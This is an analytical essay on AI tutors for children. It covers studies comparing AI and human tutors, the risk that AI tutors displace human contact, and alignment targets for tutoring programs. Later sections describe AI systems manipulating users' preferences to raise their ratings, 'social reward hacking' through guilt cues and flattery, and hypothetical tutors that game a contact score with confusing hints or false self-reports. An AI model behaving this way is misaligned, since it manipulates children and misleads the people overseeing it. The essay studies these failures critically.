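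Ben's teacher also expected him to be civil and noticed when he was miserable. Suppose the program does neither, and his parents and football coach make up half the loss. By the rough model used earlier, his net loss is 30 × 1 × 0.5, or 15 minutes' worth of mentoring a week, which is nine hours over the year. That is about 4 per cent of the 220 hours that a typical pair spent together in Big Brothers Big Sisters. It is a small loss for a boy with parents and a coach. If he had neither, the loss would be twice as large, and he would have fewer other people to turn to.

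Kofi had no time with a mentor to lose. His likely gain can be estimated from a trial of Rori, a mathematics tutor that children use through WhatsApp. Owen Henkel and colleagues tested it in 11 schools in Ghana. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, students who had two sessions a week with Rori in school improved by about 0.36 standard deviations more than those who did not. Both groups kept their ordinary mathematics lessons.

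Ben's 0.13 compares the program with other remedial teaching, while Kofi's 0.36 compares extra mathematics with no extra mathematics, so the difference doesn't show that Rori is a better tutor than Khanmigo. Some of Kofi's gain might have come from spending another hour a week on mathematics in any form.

Averaging over both boys would hide what happened to Ben. If a school gives an AI tutor to 100 children, and 20 of them lose half an hour a week with a teacher while 80 lose nothing, the average loss is only six minutes a week. To find out whether its AI tutor displaces people, a school has to ask about each child, beginning with those who used to get extra help.

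Kofi's zero also depends on what his school would otherwise have done with the money. Khan Academy with Khanmigo costs about $15 a year per student, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. At $3,000 a child, giving up 200 licences would pay for one child's tutor, so the price of the software rarely stops a school from hiring people. The bigger risk is that officials who already have the software decide they no longer need to pay for tutors.

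### Who is left with only the machine?

Korchevskyi predicts that only families who can pay will have human teachers. In support, he cites a Pew finding that one in five teenagers from families with incomes below $30,000 do all or almost all of their homework with chatbots, compared with 7 per cent of those from families with incomes of $75,000 or more.

Other surveys seem to contradict him. In a survey by Laird and colleagues, 58 per cent of parents with household incomes of up to $50,000 said their child had used AI, compared with 81 per cent of those with $100,000 or more. *Teens and the AI Future* (2026), from the non-profit Britebound, reports that teenagers in ordinary public schools, those whose parents didn't go to college, and Black and Hispanic teenagers use AI less often and for fewer things. But Common Sense Media found little difference by income in whether children use AI. Pew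 found that about six in ten Black or Hispanic teenagers have used chatbots for schoolwork, compared with roughly half of white teenagers, according to the California School Boards Association's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*.

Some of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish trying AI from relying on it. A lawyer's daughter may use it for a dozen things and still do her own homework because her mother checks it, while a boy whose parents work evenings may use it only to get his homework done. A result from Britebound's survey, reported by Langreo and Baker, fits this picture. Public-school teenagers whose parents have no four-year degree were more likely than others to use AI only to get answers, and so were Black teenagers. But the surveys included no question about who was at home to help, so the link with a shortage of adults is a reasonable guess. Their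 findings on race also differ in ways that this distinction doesn't fully explain.

Income is only a rough guide to which children lack human contact, since some lonely children surely come from rich families. Among children who often feel lonely, 14 per cent told Common Sense Media that they would take their feelings to a chatbot before anyone else, compared with 3 per cent of children who hardly ever or never feel lonely. Most of the lonely children would still go to a person first.

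If a school replaces human tutors with a program, struggling students may lose their tutor and not use the program. In the reading trials, among the children working alone, those who used the program were more likely to be good students already and less likely to be receiving special education. By contrast, children who find it hard to concentrate on schoolwork use general chatbots for it more often than other children do. These findings suggest that a child who is behind may ignore a program that asks him questions and go home to one that gives him answers.

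## How do AI tutors compare with human tutors when both are tested?

The displacement argument also assumes that an AI tutor fails to provide what a human mentor did. Researchers have begun to test this directly by giving some students a human tutor and others an AI tutor, then comparing the results. Some have looked beyond test scores at how hard students worked, how they felt and whether they thought the tutor cared. The two studies that looked most closely at feelings tested students aged 16 to 19, who spent less than an hour with each tutor.

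### Forty minutes of hard mathematics

Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan of the University of Cambridge published one such comparison in November 2026. Ennion (2025) explains the design in *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors*. About 150 students at an English sixth-form college were given eight mathematics questions meant to be too hard for them, and could attempt as many as they liked. The questions came in two sections and grew progressively harder. Ennion randomly assigned each student to get help from a human teacher, a simplified version of Khanmigo or the internet.

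In *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Zhang (2026) writes that each section lasted 20 minutes. The teacher and the AI tutor both gave hints but not answers, and the search engine's AI features were switched off. Students with the teacher solved the most problems and reported the largest drop in difficulty from the first section to the second, although the questions got harder. Students with the AI tutor reported more effort in the second section than students with the teacher did.

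Afterwards, 5.8 per cent of the students with a teacher said they felt stressed, compared with 19.2 per cent of those with the AI tutor and 32 per cent of those with the search engine. These percentages match 3 of 52 students, 10 of 52 and 16 of 50, and the three groups add up to the 154 questionnaires analysed. The difference between the teacher and AI tutor groups is therefore seven students, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 times in 100. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the teacher and search engine groups much less often.

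The result for effort is harder to interpret. Ennion thinks the AI tutor helped students to keep going, while the teacher was better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting to them. But students with the program, who solved fewer problems than those with the teacher, may have reported more effort because the program left more of the work to them. The extra effort could still have been good for them if it helped them remember more, but showing that would require a later test without help. *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search* (Downes, 2026), a commentary that shares the study's title, suggests that students may have had an easier time with the teacher because people are better at motivating and challenging students, or because machines offer a different kind of support.

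At the end, students chose how difficult they wanted some future questions to be. The three groups' choices did not differ significantly, and they depended mostly on how much students had liked a challenge beforehand. Forty minutes of help was unlikely to change that preference.

The experiment took place in one college, and its grant paid for "a human teacher". If one person did all the teaching, the experiment can't separate the benefit of having a human teacher from the benefit of having that particular teacher. However, a different study from Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the university's publishing and exams organisation, also favours human tutors. The organisation's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes AI teaching as fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching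 maths* (2026) adds that one AI tool struggled to give students good feedback.

### A teacher behind every message

In the trial on the Eedi platform, teachers either worked alone or had an AI model draft their messages. On every mathematics outcome, students did at least as well with the model's help as with a teacher alone. These results don't necessarily contradict Ennion's, because Ennion compared a person with a program.

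*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that the teachers approved 76.4 per cent of the model's 3,617 drafts after changing at most two characters, often to delete an emoji. In a later review of the drafts, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful. In *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, Stanford SCALE says the results suggest that AI can be a reliable instructional tool on its own. In the trial, however, teachers supervised the model throughout. If a chat contained five messages from the model, each with an independent 76.4 per cent chance of needing no more than a two-character change, only 26 per cent of chats (0.764⁵) would need no larger edit. The true share is probably higher, because edits are likely to cluster in the chats that go badly, which are also the chats in which a student working alone would most need a teacher.

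Many of the teachers' edits supplied what a person might be expected to add, including some of the warmth in the AI sessions. Besides slowing or shortening the questioning, teachers changed the tone or persona of the messages in 19.5 per cent of edits. One teacher liked to greet a student she had helped before by name and with some surprise at seeing her again. The model couldn't do this because its instructions contained nothing about earlier sessions. Another teacher thought the model's emojis seemed fake and that students noticed.

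The trial therefore can't show how students relate to an AI tutor. The screen looked the same in both kinds of session, and the model wrote under a human name, such as Claire. A student who grew fond of Claire might have been responding to the program, the teacher who corrected it, or both. The 74's *AI tutors, with a little human help, offer ‘reliable’ instruction, study finds* reports that chats with the supervised model were longer than chats with a teacher alone. That could mean students enjoyed them more, or that the model asked too many questions. Only 27 students answered the survey at the end, and its published results compare tutoring of either kind with prewritten hints.

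Liz Cohen, who wrote a book about school tutoring programmes, told The 74 that she doubts the results apply to younger children, especially in typed chats. She also expects frustrated or uninterested students to give up more easily on a program than on a person. Her 12-year-old daughter stops using an AI mathematics tutor when she can't get the answer.

A larger trial should settle some of these doubts. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) sets out a plan for 1,200 students in Years 8 to 10, aged about 12 to 15, at ten British schools. Unlike in the first trial, each student keeps the same kind of help for a whole term:

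1. 225 students get Eedi's standard written explanations and practice.
2. 375 chat with a supervised AI model that knows only the current question, the student's answer and the likely misconception.
3. 375 chat with a supervised model that also has a record of the student's past performance and misconceptions.
4. 225 chat with a teacher working without AI.

The third group could help show how much of a familiar tutor's benefit comes from knowing a child's old mistakes. If the record makes no difference, the relationship becomes a more likely explanation.

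Eedi Labs planned to run the sessions from April to June 2026, and the registry entry lists no results. The main outcome is a standard mathematics test. The researchers also planned to ask students about their motivation, their confidence in their ability and their attitudes to learning from errors, and to study how the tutors felt. The plan includes no measure of whether students trusted the tutors or felt known by them. Teachers check the AI messages in this trial too, so even a clear success wouldn't show that a child can safely do without the teacher.

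### Changing only the label

Human and AI tutors usually give different help, so a student's feelings about them may depend on the help itself or on what she believes about the tutor. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) separated these two influences by using the same tutor under both labels. The 27 participants, aged 18 and 19, were taking introductory programming courses at university. Each had two typed chat sessions of about half an hour, one with a tutor labelled human and one with a tutor labelled AI. The same researcher wrote the messages in both sessions, following the same guidelines. From the eleventh participant on, the researcher didn't know which label the student had seen.

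The students thought both tutors taught well and felt equally competent after each session. The clearest difference was in how connected they felt to the tutor (relatedness). The median score was 19 out of 24 for the tutor they thought was human and 16 for the one they thought was AI. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4 times in 100. Because the researchers made four such comparisons, they set a stricter threshold of 1.25 in 100, which this result did not meet.

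The interviews suggest that the difference was real for at least some students. Eleven of the 27 questioned whether an AI could offer real care or connection. One objected when the AI tutor wrote "haha" because the student believed it wasn't laughing, although a person had typed the message. Earlier research that Vu and colleagues cite similarly found that some students discounted praise when they thought it came from a computer, since they assumed the computer praised everybody.

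Nine students were also more sociable with the supposedly human tutor. One greeted that tutor as "o captain my captain", got a scripted reply and felt let down. The student said it was less frustrating to imagine that the tutor was an AI. People expect another person to return their friendliness, and a student who doesn't expect this from a program may also feel less obliged to be friendly to it. Children in Ying Xu's experiments likewise said more to an adult than to a smart speaker.

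But five students felt more pressure or anxiety with the supposed human, and one thought the AI wouldn't judge them however many mistakes they made. Some found the pressure useful because it made them try harder. This seems to conflict with the Cambridge result, in which students with a teacher were the least stressed, but the experiments may have measured different things. Vu and colleagues gave students the same help under both labels, so their result may reflect only the discomfort of thinking a person was watching. Judging by the problems they solved, Ennion's students also got better help from their teacher, which may have more than made up for any discomfort.

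The experiment could have underestimated the effect of the label, because Vu and colleagues never checked whether students believed it, and several thought the "human" sounded like an AI. The results also may not apply to children. A ten-year-old probably knows that an AI tutor isn't alive, but she may care less than a university student about whether its praise is sincere. Some of the younger children in the robot experiments preferred to tell a secret to a robot.

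### An AI tutor for the child or an adviser for the adult

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested more than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8, mostly aged 11 to 14, in the same Tennessee district as the Khanmigo trial. All spent one mathematics lesson on NUMI, a practice program that showed videos, set questions and explained the solutions. The researchers randomly gave some pupils an AI tutor inside the program. They also required some pupils, with or without the AI tutor, to get three questions right in a row before moving on. This is a simple version of mastery learning, in which pupils practise a topic until they show they understand it.

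The AI tutor stepped in after mistakes, so pupils couldn't ignore it as easily as many children had ignored other AI tutors. Among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, those with the AI tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. They needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer, but took almost three minutes longer. The AI tutor also affected which pupils made mistakes, so this comparison isn't quite fair.

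A week later, 40.2 per cent of pupils with the AI tutor correctly answered a test question on the first exercise, compared with 37.0 per cent without it, a difference that chance could explain. The three-in-a-row rule alone made pupils 28.7 percentage points more likely to reach three correct answers in a row, but had no detectable effect on their results a week later. Persistence helped only if something useful happened after a mistake, and even then the gain was small and uncertain.

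NUMI's AI tutor therefore looks slightly better than the same software without the tutor. The trial had no group with human tutors, and it removed most human help from both groups. Teachers could fix technical problems but not answer mathematics questions, and pupils had to work silently. These restrictions help isolate the AI tutor's effect, but a school that ran every lesson this way would remove the human contact that people worry AI tutors will displace.

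AI can also make students less engaged. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports a University of Maryland experiment in which Jing Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses for a semester. Their students, who were adults, became less engaged and got lower grades. Barshay contrasts this with Goblins, a mathematics program that Liu studied among 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona. Pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher, and half of them used the program regularly. The regular users scored higher at the end of the year, but they may have been keener on mathematics to begin with. If pupils liked the program partly because the cartoon resembled their teacher, its appeal depended partly on the relationship the real teacher had built with them.

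Tutor CoPilot is an AI program that advises the tutor, so the child still talks to a person. While a tutor chats with a pupil, the program suggests three possible replies, which the tutor can choose from, edit or replace. In a spring 2024 trial described by Stanford SCALE, researchers randomly assigned 1,000 elementary-school pupils to tutors with or without this help. Pupils whose tutors had it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain reached nine points among pupils with less experienced or lower-rated tutors. The tutors in the trial were already using a format that raises achievement by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, so the program was improving something that tends to work.

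The program seems to have changed how the tutors taught. Tutors who used it were ten percentage points more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, while tutors without it relied more on generic encouragement. Asking a child what she thinks is at least as respectful as telling her "good job", and it probably teaches her more. The gains in mastery don't show whether the children felt closer to tutors who used the program, or noticed that some of their tutor's words came from it.

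Burns (2026), in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, also favours having human teachers and AI work together. But as with the guides at Alpha School, much depends on how many children each adult takes on. When the Eedi researchers asked their 17 tutors what was most useful about the AI model, 14 chose the ability to support several students at once. A child who shares a tutor this way still has a human tutor, in a sense, but may get to know that tutor less well.

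### What the studies measured

| Study | What it compared | Students | Time | Outcomes besides right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge experiment | AI tutor, teacher, search engine | Aged 16 to 18 | 40 minutes | Effort, stress, appetite for challenge |
| First Eedi trial | Supervised AI, teacher, written hints | Aged 13 to 15 | Seven weeks | Helpfulness of support |
| Second Eedi trial (planned) | Supervised AI with or without a record, teacher, written help | Aged about 12 to 15 | One term | Motivation, confidence, attitudes to errors |
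| Vu and colleagues | One person under two labels | Aged 18 and 19 | About 30 minutes per label | Connection, enjoyment, sense of autonomy and competence |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Practice software with or without AI | Mostly aged 11 to 14 | One lesson | Persistence and pace |
| Tutor CoPilot | Tutor with or without AI advice | Elementary school | March to May 2024 | How tutors taught |

None of these studies measured empathy, trust in teachers or how students treated other people, and none followed students for a year. The Khanmigo trial in Tennessee ran for two years and included 11-year-olds, but it measured mathematics. None of this research tested whether a year with an AI tutor changes how children under 13 treat their classmates or whether they still confide in their teachers.

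The studies also gave human tutors little chance to act as mentors. Eedi's teachers were on call, and whoever was free took the next student. The tutor in the label experiment was a stranger who stayed for an hour at most. Mr Adeyemi knew about Nadia's quarrel with her friend because he had been seeing her twice a week for months. A program that matches a stranger at typing hints about quadratic equations has matched the part of Mr Adeyemi's job that was easiest to replace.

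Researchers can already measure the social and moral outcomes missing from these comparisons, using tools such as the Zurich questionnaires on aggression and the Iowa tests with forbidden toys. But the effects may be small, which would make them harder to detect. In Zurich, even a better relationship with the class teacher was associated with a difference in aggression of only about 0.2 standard deviations. Replacing an hour a week of human tutoring with an AI tutor would probably change a child's conduct by much less.

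Eedi Labs calculates that, with 375 students in each AI group, it has a 58.6 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in mathematics. A trial would need four times as many students, or 1,500 in each group, to have the same chance of detecting half that difference. A trial measuring conduct would probably need even more, because Eedi's calculation assumes that information such as earlier test scores will explain half the variation in results, and children's behaviour is rarely so predictable. A smaller trial could miss a real difference in kindness between children taught by an AI tutor and children taught by a person.

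## What should an AI tutor for children aim at?

A company that makes an AI tutor may test hundreds of small changes a year, such as a new greeting or a longer wait before the first hint, and keep those that improve a chosen measure. Over time, these choices shape the program around that measure. Trials that compare AI tutors with people mostly count right answers, so a company guided by them would get a program that increases right answers, along with any side effects the trials didn't measure. The company's alignment target, the standard it wants the program to meet, therefore deserves at least as much debate as the program's features.

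### Minutes, stars and marks

For anyone worried about displacement, time on the app is the worst target, because a minute that the program takes from Nadia's conversation with her mother counts as a success. Time is the easiest target to measure, and there is a real case for it. Many children in the Tennessee and reading trials hardly used their tutors, and children can't learn from a program they don't open. But a company that keeps whatever adds minutes would also keep a cartoon owl that looks sad when Nadia logs off. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine built to make paperclips that turns everything, including its makers, into paperclips. She cites the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths's view that social media already does something similar with attention.

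Nadia could instead rate each session out of five stars. Her ratings matter because only she knows whether a hint made her feel stupid, and because she won't learn much from a program she can't stand. But when she's tired, she would give five stars to a program that told her the answer and called her a genius. Adults in the experiments on quarrels also gave higher ratings to replies that flattered them.

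Marks on a mathematics test are harder to raise through charm. They reflect skills Nadia needs, and her mother can see them. A program can still raise them in poor ways, such as by drilling the dozen types of question that come up every year. The bigger problem is that marks leave out much of what good teachers do, as Kirabo Jackson's results from North Carolina suggest. If marks are the only target, a change that gains Nadia half a mark but takes away an hour a week with her teacher counts as an improvement.

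### What adults ask for and what children are owed

An AI tutor should normally do what Nadia's mother and teacher tell it, such as giving no lessons after eight o'clock or using number lines with the class. They know her, will still know her next year, and have to answer for how she turns out. But they won't have left instructions for the evening when a friend stops speaking to her. Adults also disagree, as separated parents often do, and some of their instructions are bad for the child. A program that obeyed every adult in charge would obey a father who told it to send him every word his daughter types, or to tell her that her mother doesn't love her.

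The usual answer is that an AI tutor should put the child's interests before anybody's instructions. The United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1989, and every member state except the United States has ratified it. Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in official decisions about children. Under Article 5, parents have the right to guide a child in keeping with her "evolving capacities", so their authority shrinks as she grows. Article 12 gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them, and requires adults to give those views weight according to her age and maturity.

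A child's best interests are the right kind of target, because they can include Nadia's arithmetic, her friendships and her sleep. But the term is vague, so people who apply it rely on their own ideas of a good life. Officials in Australia and Canada once took Indigenous children from their families, supposedly for the children's good. A company that adopted this target would still have to decide what those interests are.

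The American philosopher Joel Feinberg was more definite in his 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future*. A small child can't yet use some rights, such as the right to choose her own religion or career, but adults can violate them in advance by making the later choice impossible. Feinberg thought that adults hold such rights in trust for the child. He discussed a 1972 case in which the American Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade, and he worried that schooling fit for only one way of life closes off the others. On this view, a tutor must teach Nadia fractions, because an eighteen-year-old who can't handle them can't choose engineering. It also must not leave her at eighteen unable to confide in a person or make up after a quarrel, because nearly every life she might choose requires those abilities.

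Claudia Mills, another philosopher, objected in 2003 that every childhood rules out some options. A girl who spends her afternoons at the piano will not become an Olympic swimmer, and if her childhood kept every option open, she would learn nothing in depth. Mills seems right, but her objection does little to weaken the modest version of the idea, which is to protect a few abilities that most lives need.

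Feinberg himself saw a harder problem. Adults are supposed to protect the interests of the woman Nadia will become, but what that woman wants will depend partly on how they raise her. If they bring her up to love farming, she will probably be glad that they did. An AI tutor that talks to her every day for years also shapes the woman who will later judge its influence.

### A tutor that changes its own judge

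Most methods of training AI systems assume that what the user wants stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens without that assumption. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a program that learns by reward. At each step, the program acts, the state of the world changes with certain probabilities, and a reward function scores the step. The program's task is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

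Carroll and colleagues add the user's frame of mind, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the program's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same person can therefore score the same step differently at different times, so someone must decide which scores count before adding them up. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under the reward function of every θ she might reach.

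In one of their examples, a program can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first at −100, but seeing it would make him a believer, and believers rate each further theory at +100. A program that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him, because the total is positive by the third theory (−100 + 100 + 100). They also prove, for a simple class of cases, that a program that looks far enough ahead will change a user's preferences whenever the changed user would give it higher ratings on average.

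The same arithmetic applies to ordinary teaching. Suppose that at each of ten sessions a tutor can push Nadia to work a problem out before it helps her, or leave her alone. She hates the first push and rates it −3, but it gives her a taste for working things out, and she rates every later push +2. If the program stops pushing, she loses the taste again. Leaving her alone always scores 0, and without the program her taste would not have changed. The eight targets that Carroll and colleagues compare give these results:

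| What the program tries to maximise | Total if it always pushes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Her rating of each session at the time | −3 + (9 × 2) = 15 | Pushes |
| Her rating of all ten sessions by her taste at the end | 10 × 2 = 20 | Pushes |
| Her rating of all ten by her taste at the start | 10 × −3 = −30 | Leaves her alone |
| Her rating of all ten by the taste she would have had without the program | −30 | Leaves her alone |
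| Her rating at the time, so long as her taste develops as it would have without the program | Not allowed | Leaves her alone |
| Her rating of the next session only | −3 | Leaves her alone |
| A rating by whichever taste somebody has picked as the right one | −30 or 20 | Depends on the pick |
| Any of her ratings, so long as no version of her does worse than without the program | Not allowed | Leaves her alone |

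Most parents would want the program to push. But the same table could describe a program that coaxes Nadia to spend break talking to it instead of playing outside, which she dislikes at first and then comes to prefer. Most parents would want that program to leave her alone. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that, in their own examples, changing the story behind the numbers can make an objectionable influence look desirable. So Nadia's ratings, however one adds them up, can't distinguish a good teacher from a program that lures her away from her friends.

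An adult has some protection here, because people can require a program to respect what he wanted before he started using it. In another of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to refuse any future orders she makes for unhealthy food, and later asks it for a burger. The assistant has some reason to honor her earlier request, since she made it as an adult who knew her own weaknesses. Nadia's wishes at ten have less authority over her at fifteen, because growing up partly means outgrowing such wishes, and a tutor that kept serving them would hinder that. The wishes she ends up with are no safer as a guide, since anyone who changes a child can claim that she will later approve.

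The last row of the table is the cautious choice, and Carroll and colleagues favour something close to it where it is workable. It would protect Nadia from the worst outcomes, but it would also rule out any lesson that a reluctant pupil dislikes and is later glad of, which includes much of what schools teach. They note that influence may be the whole purpose of an educational assistant. They conclude that designers must either accept a program that often does nothing or judge for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. Only the second option is practical for a tutor. Someone has to judge, independently of the child's ratings, that it is good for her to learn to persist and bad for her to give up her friends.

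### When the child is fond of the program

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) consider what happens when a user feels that she has a relationship with the program. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean fitting an AI system to human goals while allowing for how the system and user influence each other socially and emotionally. The relationship can change what the user wants and how she judges what she gets. After a year with a tutor that remembers her jokes, Nadia may want to spend more time chatting and less time on fractions. She may also rate the same explanation more highly because she likes the tutor.

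They expect such feelings to grow as programs remember more about each user. A friend differs from a ticket machine partly because no other friend would do as well and because what happened last week matters today. A tutor with a record of Nadia's past sessions begins to have both features. The same record would help it teach her, so a company that avoided the problem by leaving memory out would make a worse tutor.

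In AI safety research, reward hacking means pursuing a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. Kirk and colleagues call it social reward hacking when a system uses social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's well-being. A sad owl and constant praise would both be examples. Nobody has to intend this, because a company that keeps whatever increases conversation length or ratings will end up keeping such features.

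Their one piece of evidence about children is a 2015 study by Eddie Brummelman and colleagues, which they cite for a link between overpraise and narcissism. It supports that link less well than it seems to. The study followed Dutch schoolchildren whose parents thought them more special and more entitled than other children, and holding that belief is different from saying "well done" too often. The study also concerned parents, so it is unclear whether a program's praise could have a similar effect. Nadia may not take its praise as seriously as her mother's.

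The framework provides three questions to ask about any tutor: how it balances what a user enjoys now against what she will be glad of later, how far her choices remain her own after long influence, and whether she spends time with it at the expense of time with people. These correspond to the basic needs for competence, autonomy and belonging in a well-known psychological theory. A program that makes Nadia's homework painless may leave her feeling capable while she learns little, so Kirk and colleagues suggest making some help harder to get.

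Much of this advice relies on what users would endorse on reflection, though. A forty-year-old can look back over a month with a chatbot and decide that she'd rather have seen her sister. A ten-year-old can do this only a little, and the tutor may have helped to form the values she would judge by. Kirk and colleagues have described the problem well, but they wrote mainly about adults. Somebody else must do part of the reflecting for a child.

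### Aiming to be needed less

Gopnik observes that parents face their own alignment problem, since they have to raise intelligent creatures who share many of their values but can also reject some of them. Theories of morality as a bargain between independent adults don't fit this relationship well, because a baby has nothing to bargain with. A caregiver takes on the child's interests as part of her own. Gopnik describes the caregiver's task as turning a child who can't yet make her own decisions into someone who can.

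Gopnik proposes that people may one day have to care for intelligent machines as they care for children. Applying this idea to a machine that teaches a child goes beyond her argument, but unlike the other targets, it describes how the tutor's influence should change over time. A good caregiver influences a child heavily at first and steadily less, and judges that influence by whether the child can manage without it. In September, Nadia may need a hint on eight problems out of ten. The tutor has done its job if by December she needs three and can do as well on paper without the tablet, but not if she still needs eight, even if she rates it highly.

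Aiming for a child's growing independence also separates the two stories that the table could not. A tutor with this aim would push Nadia to work things out, because that leaves her more able to do without the program, but would not coax her indoors at break, because that leaves her less able to, even if she came to like both equally.

But a program could get the hints down to three by setting easier problems, so somebody else would need to choose the test. The child should also come to depend less on the program while still relying on people as much as she needs to, since no parent would want her to stop asking anyone for help. A company that charges by the month has an incentive to work against this aim, because it earns less from a child who no longer needs the program. Even a company that cared only about its users would struggle to avoid influencing them badly, and Carroll and colleagues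 see economic incentives that work against users' well-being as a further reason for concern. A school could weaken the company's incentive by paying for results at the end of the year rather than for hours of use.

Human caregiving also protects children by exposing them to different people's ideas. Gopnik stresses that many people help to raise a child, including grandparents, siblings and neighbours. If Nadia's grandmother has an odd idea about money, Nadia also hears different ideas from her mother and Ms Reyes, and children in other families hear different ideas from their own grandmothers. A single popular tutor could give the same odd idea to a million children. An AI tutor is therefore safer as one influence among several, which is another reason to care whether it displaces the others.

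### Scoring two tutors

A company's concern for human contact affects its AI tutor only if contact counts in the score the company uses to choose between versions. Suppose a company compares two versions over a term. Tutor A keeps a pupil, Nadia, practising alone and answers all her questions itself. She gains 0.10 standard deviations in mathematics but talks with her parents and teacher 20 minutes a week less than she would without the tutor. Tutor B stops ten minutes early and has her explain a problem to someone. She gains 0.08 standard deviations and talks with her parents and teacher 10 minutes a week more than she would without the tutor.

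Tutor A scores higher on learning alone. But if the company adds 0.001 to the score for every weekly minute of contact gained and subtracts 0.001 for every minute lost, Tutor B scores higher: A gets 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, and B gets 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.09.

The result depends on the weight given to contact. The tutors differ by 0.02 standard deviations in learning and by 30 minutes a week in contact, so B scores higher whenever a minute is worth more than about 0.0007 standard deviations (0.02 ÷ 30). No experiment can determine the right weight, because it is a judgment about how much one good matters relative to another. But the company can ask parents in terms they understand. A gain of 0.02 standard deviations would move a child in the middle of a group past fewer than one other child in a hundred. Many parents would surely give up that gain for half an hour a week of talk with their daughter.

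The new score creates new ways to cheat. Tutor C gives hints so confusing that Nadia has to fetch her father. Tutor D works like A, but at the end of each of her five weekly sessions it asks whether she has talked to anyone about her work, and the company counts each "yes" as ten minutes. Nadia soon learns that answering "yes" is the quickest way to end the session.

| Tutor | Learning gain | Minutes of contact recorded | Score | Real change in contact |
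|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: practice alone | 0.10 | −20 | 0.08 | −20 |
| B: explain a problem to someone | 0.08 | +10 | 0.09 | +10 |
| C: confusing hints | 0.04 | +60 | 0.10 | +60, mostly arguments about fractions |
| D: asks and believes her | 0.10 | +50 | 0.15 | −20 |

The two tutors that are worst for Nadia's family now have the highest scores. The company could have found them without intending to, just by testing changes and keeping the ones that raised the score.

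One fix is for the company to stop rewarding extra contact. It would instead reject any tutor that reduces contact and choose whichever of the rest teaches the most. That removes the reward for confusing hints, so the company would choose B over C. Only a better measure would catch D, whose recorded contact is false. Even an accurate count of minutes wouldn't distinguish a quarrel over homework from a talk about a lost friend.

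### Should it teach right and wrong?

A mathematics program can't entirely avoid teaching morals, even though some parents would prefer that it did. If a child types that a classmate is stupid and the program simply moves on to the next problem, he may conclude that nobody minds. Calling the remark unkind also teaches him something about morals, but it doesn't impose the values of one religion or political party, since even three-year-olds think it wrong to hurt people.

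Neutrality makes more sense on questions where decent adults disagree, such as whether to eat meat or what happens after death. Parents would complain if a teacher told a class of thirty ten-year-olds her own answers, and an AI tutor can reach far more children. The tutor could tell Nadia what different people believe and why, and suggest that she ask at home. This is less than a full moral education, which a fractions tutor has no mandate to give.

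A tutor that asks questions and keeps its opinions to itself, as in Socratic dialogue or Kohlberg's dilemma discussions, still steers the child by choosing which questions to ask. "How do you think Nadia felt?" is a good question largely because whoever asks it has decided that her feelings matter. Endless questions can also make a settled matter seem open. If Leo asks whether it was all right to laugh at her, the tutor should eventually answer him.

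A tutor that does give answers needs a source for them. Suppose Leo's father has told him to hit back if anyone hits him, while his school tells him to fetch a teacher, and Leo uses the same tutor in class and at home. If the tutor follows whoever is in charge at the time, it will teach him one rule at school and the other at home. If it always sides with the school, it undermines his father, and Article 29 of the Convention includes respect for a child's parents among the aims of education. But those aims also include preparing the child for life in a free society, alongside people of other backgrounds, so the tutor can't always defer to his father either.

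A sensible tutor would tell Leo the school's rule and the reason for it, and would admit that his father sees it differently. It would not help him plan a fight, no matter who had approved of it. It would also suggest that he talk to his father and Ms Reyes, who can argue it out with each other in a way that neither can with a program. This approach does not interfere with a family's unusual values unless they would harm the child or someone else, though people will still disagree about what counts as harm.

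Leo and Nadia should have a say, which means asking for their reasons and replying to them, rather than counting stars. Suppose Nadia asks the program not to tell Ms Reyes about the friend who stopped speaking to her. Her wish is a good reason to keep quiet about an ordinary falling-out, and it should count for more when she is fifteen. But if she were in danger, an adult would have to know even if she objected, and she should hear about that limit before she confides anything. A school could also ask its pupils what they want from a tutor before it buys one, because ten-year-olds know which adults they would miss, even though they are poor judges of teaching methods.

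No trial has compared these approaches with children, so the case for a narrow moral role rests on argument, mainly about scale. Gopnik holds that each generation has to find some new values to suit a changed world. Children will find that harder if most of them learned the old ones from the same program.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

Most tutoring companies build on language models from a few large developers, whose own aims therefore reach many children. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This rules out total time spent as a target, but it leaves OpenAI to decide which time benefits a child.

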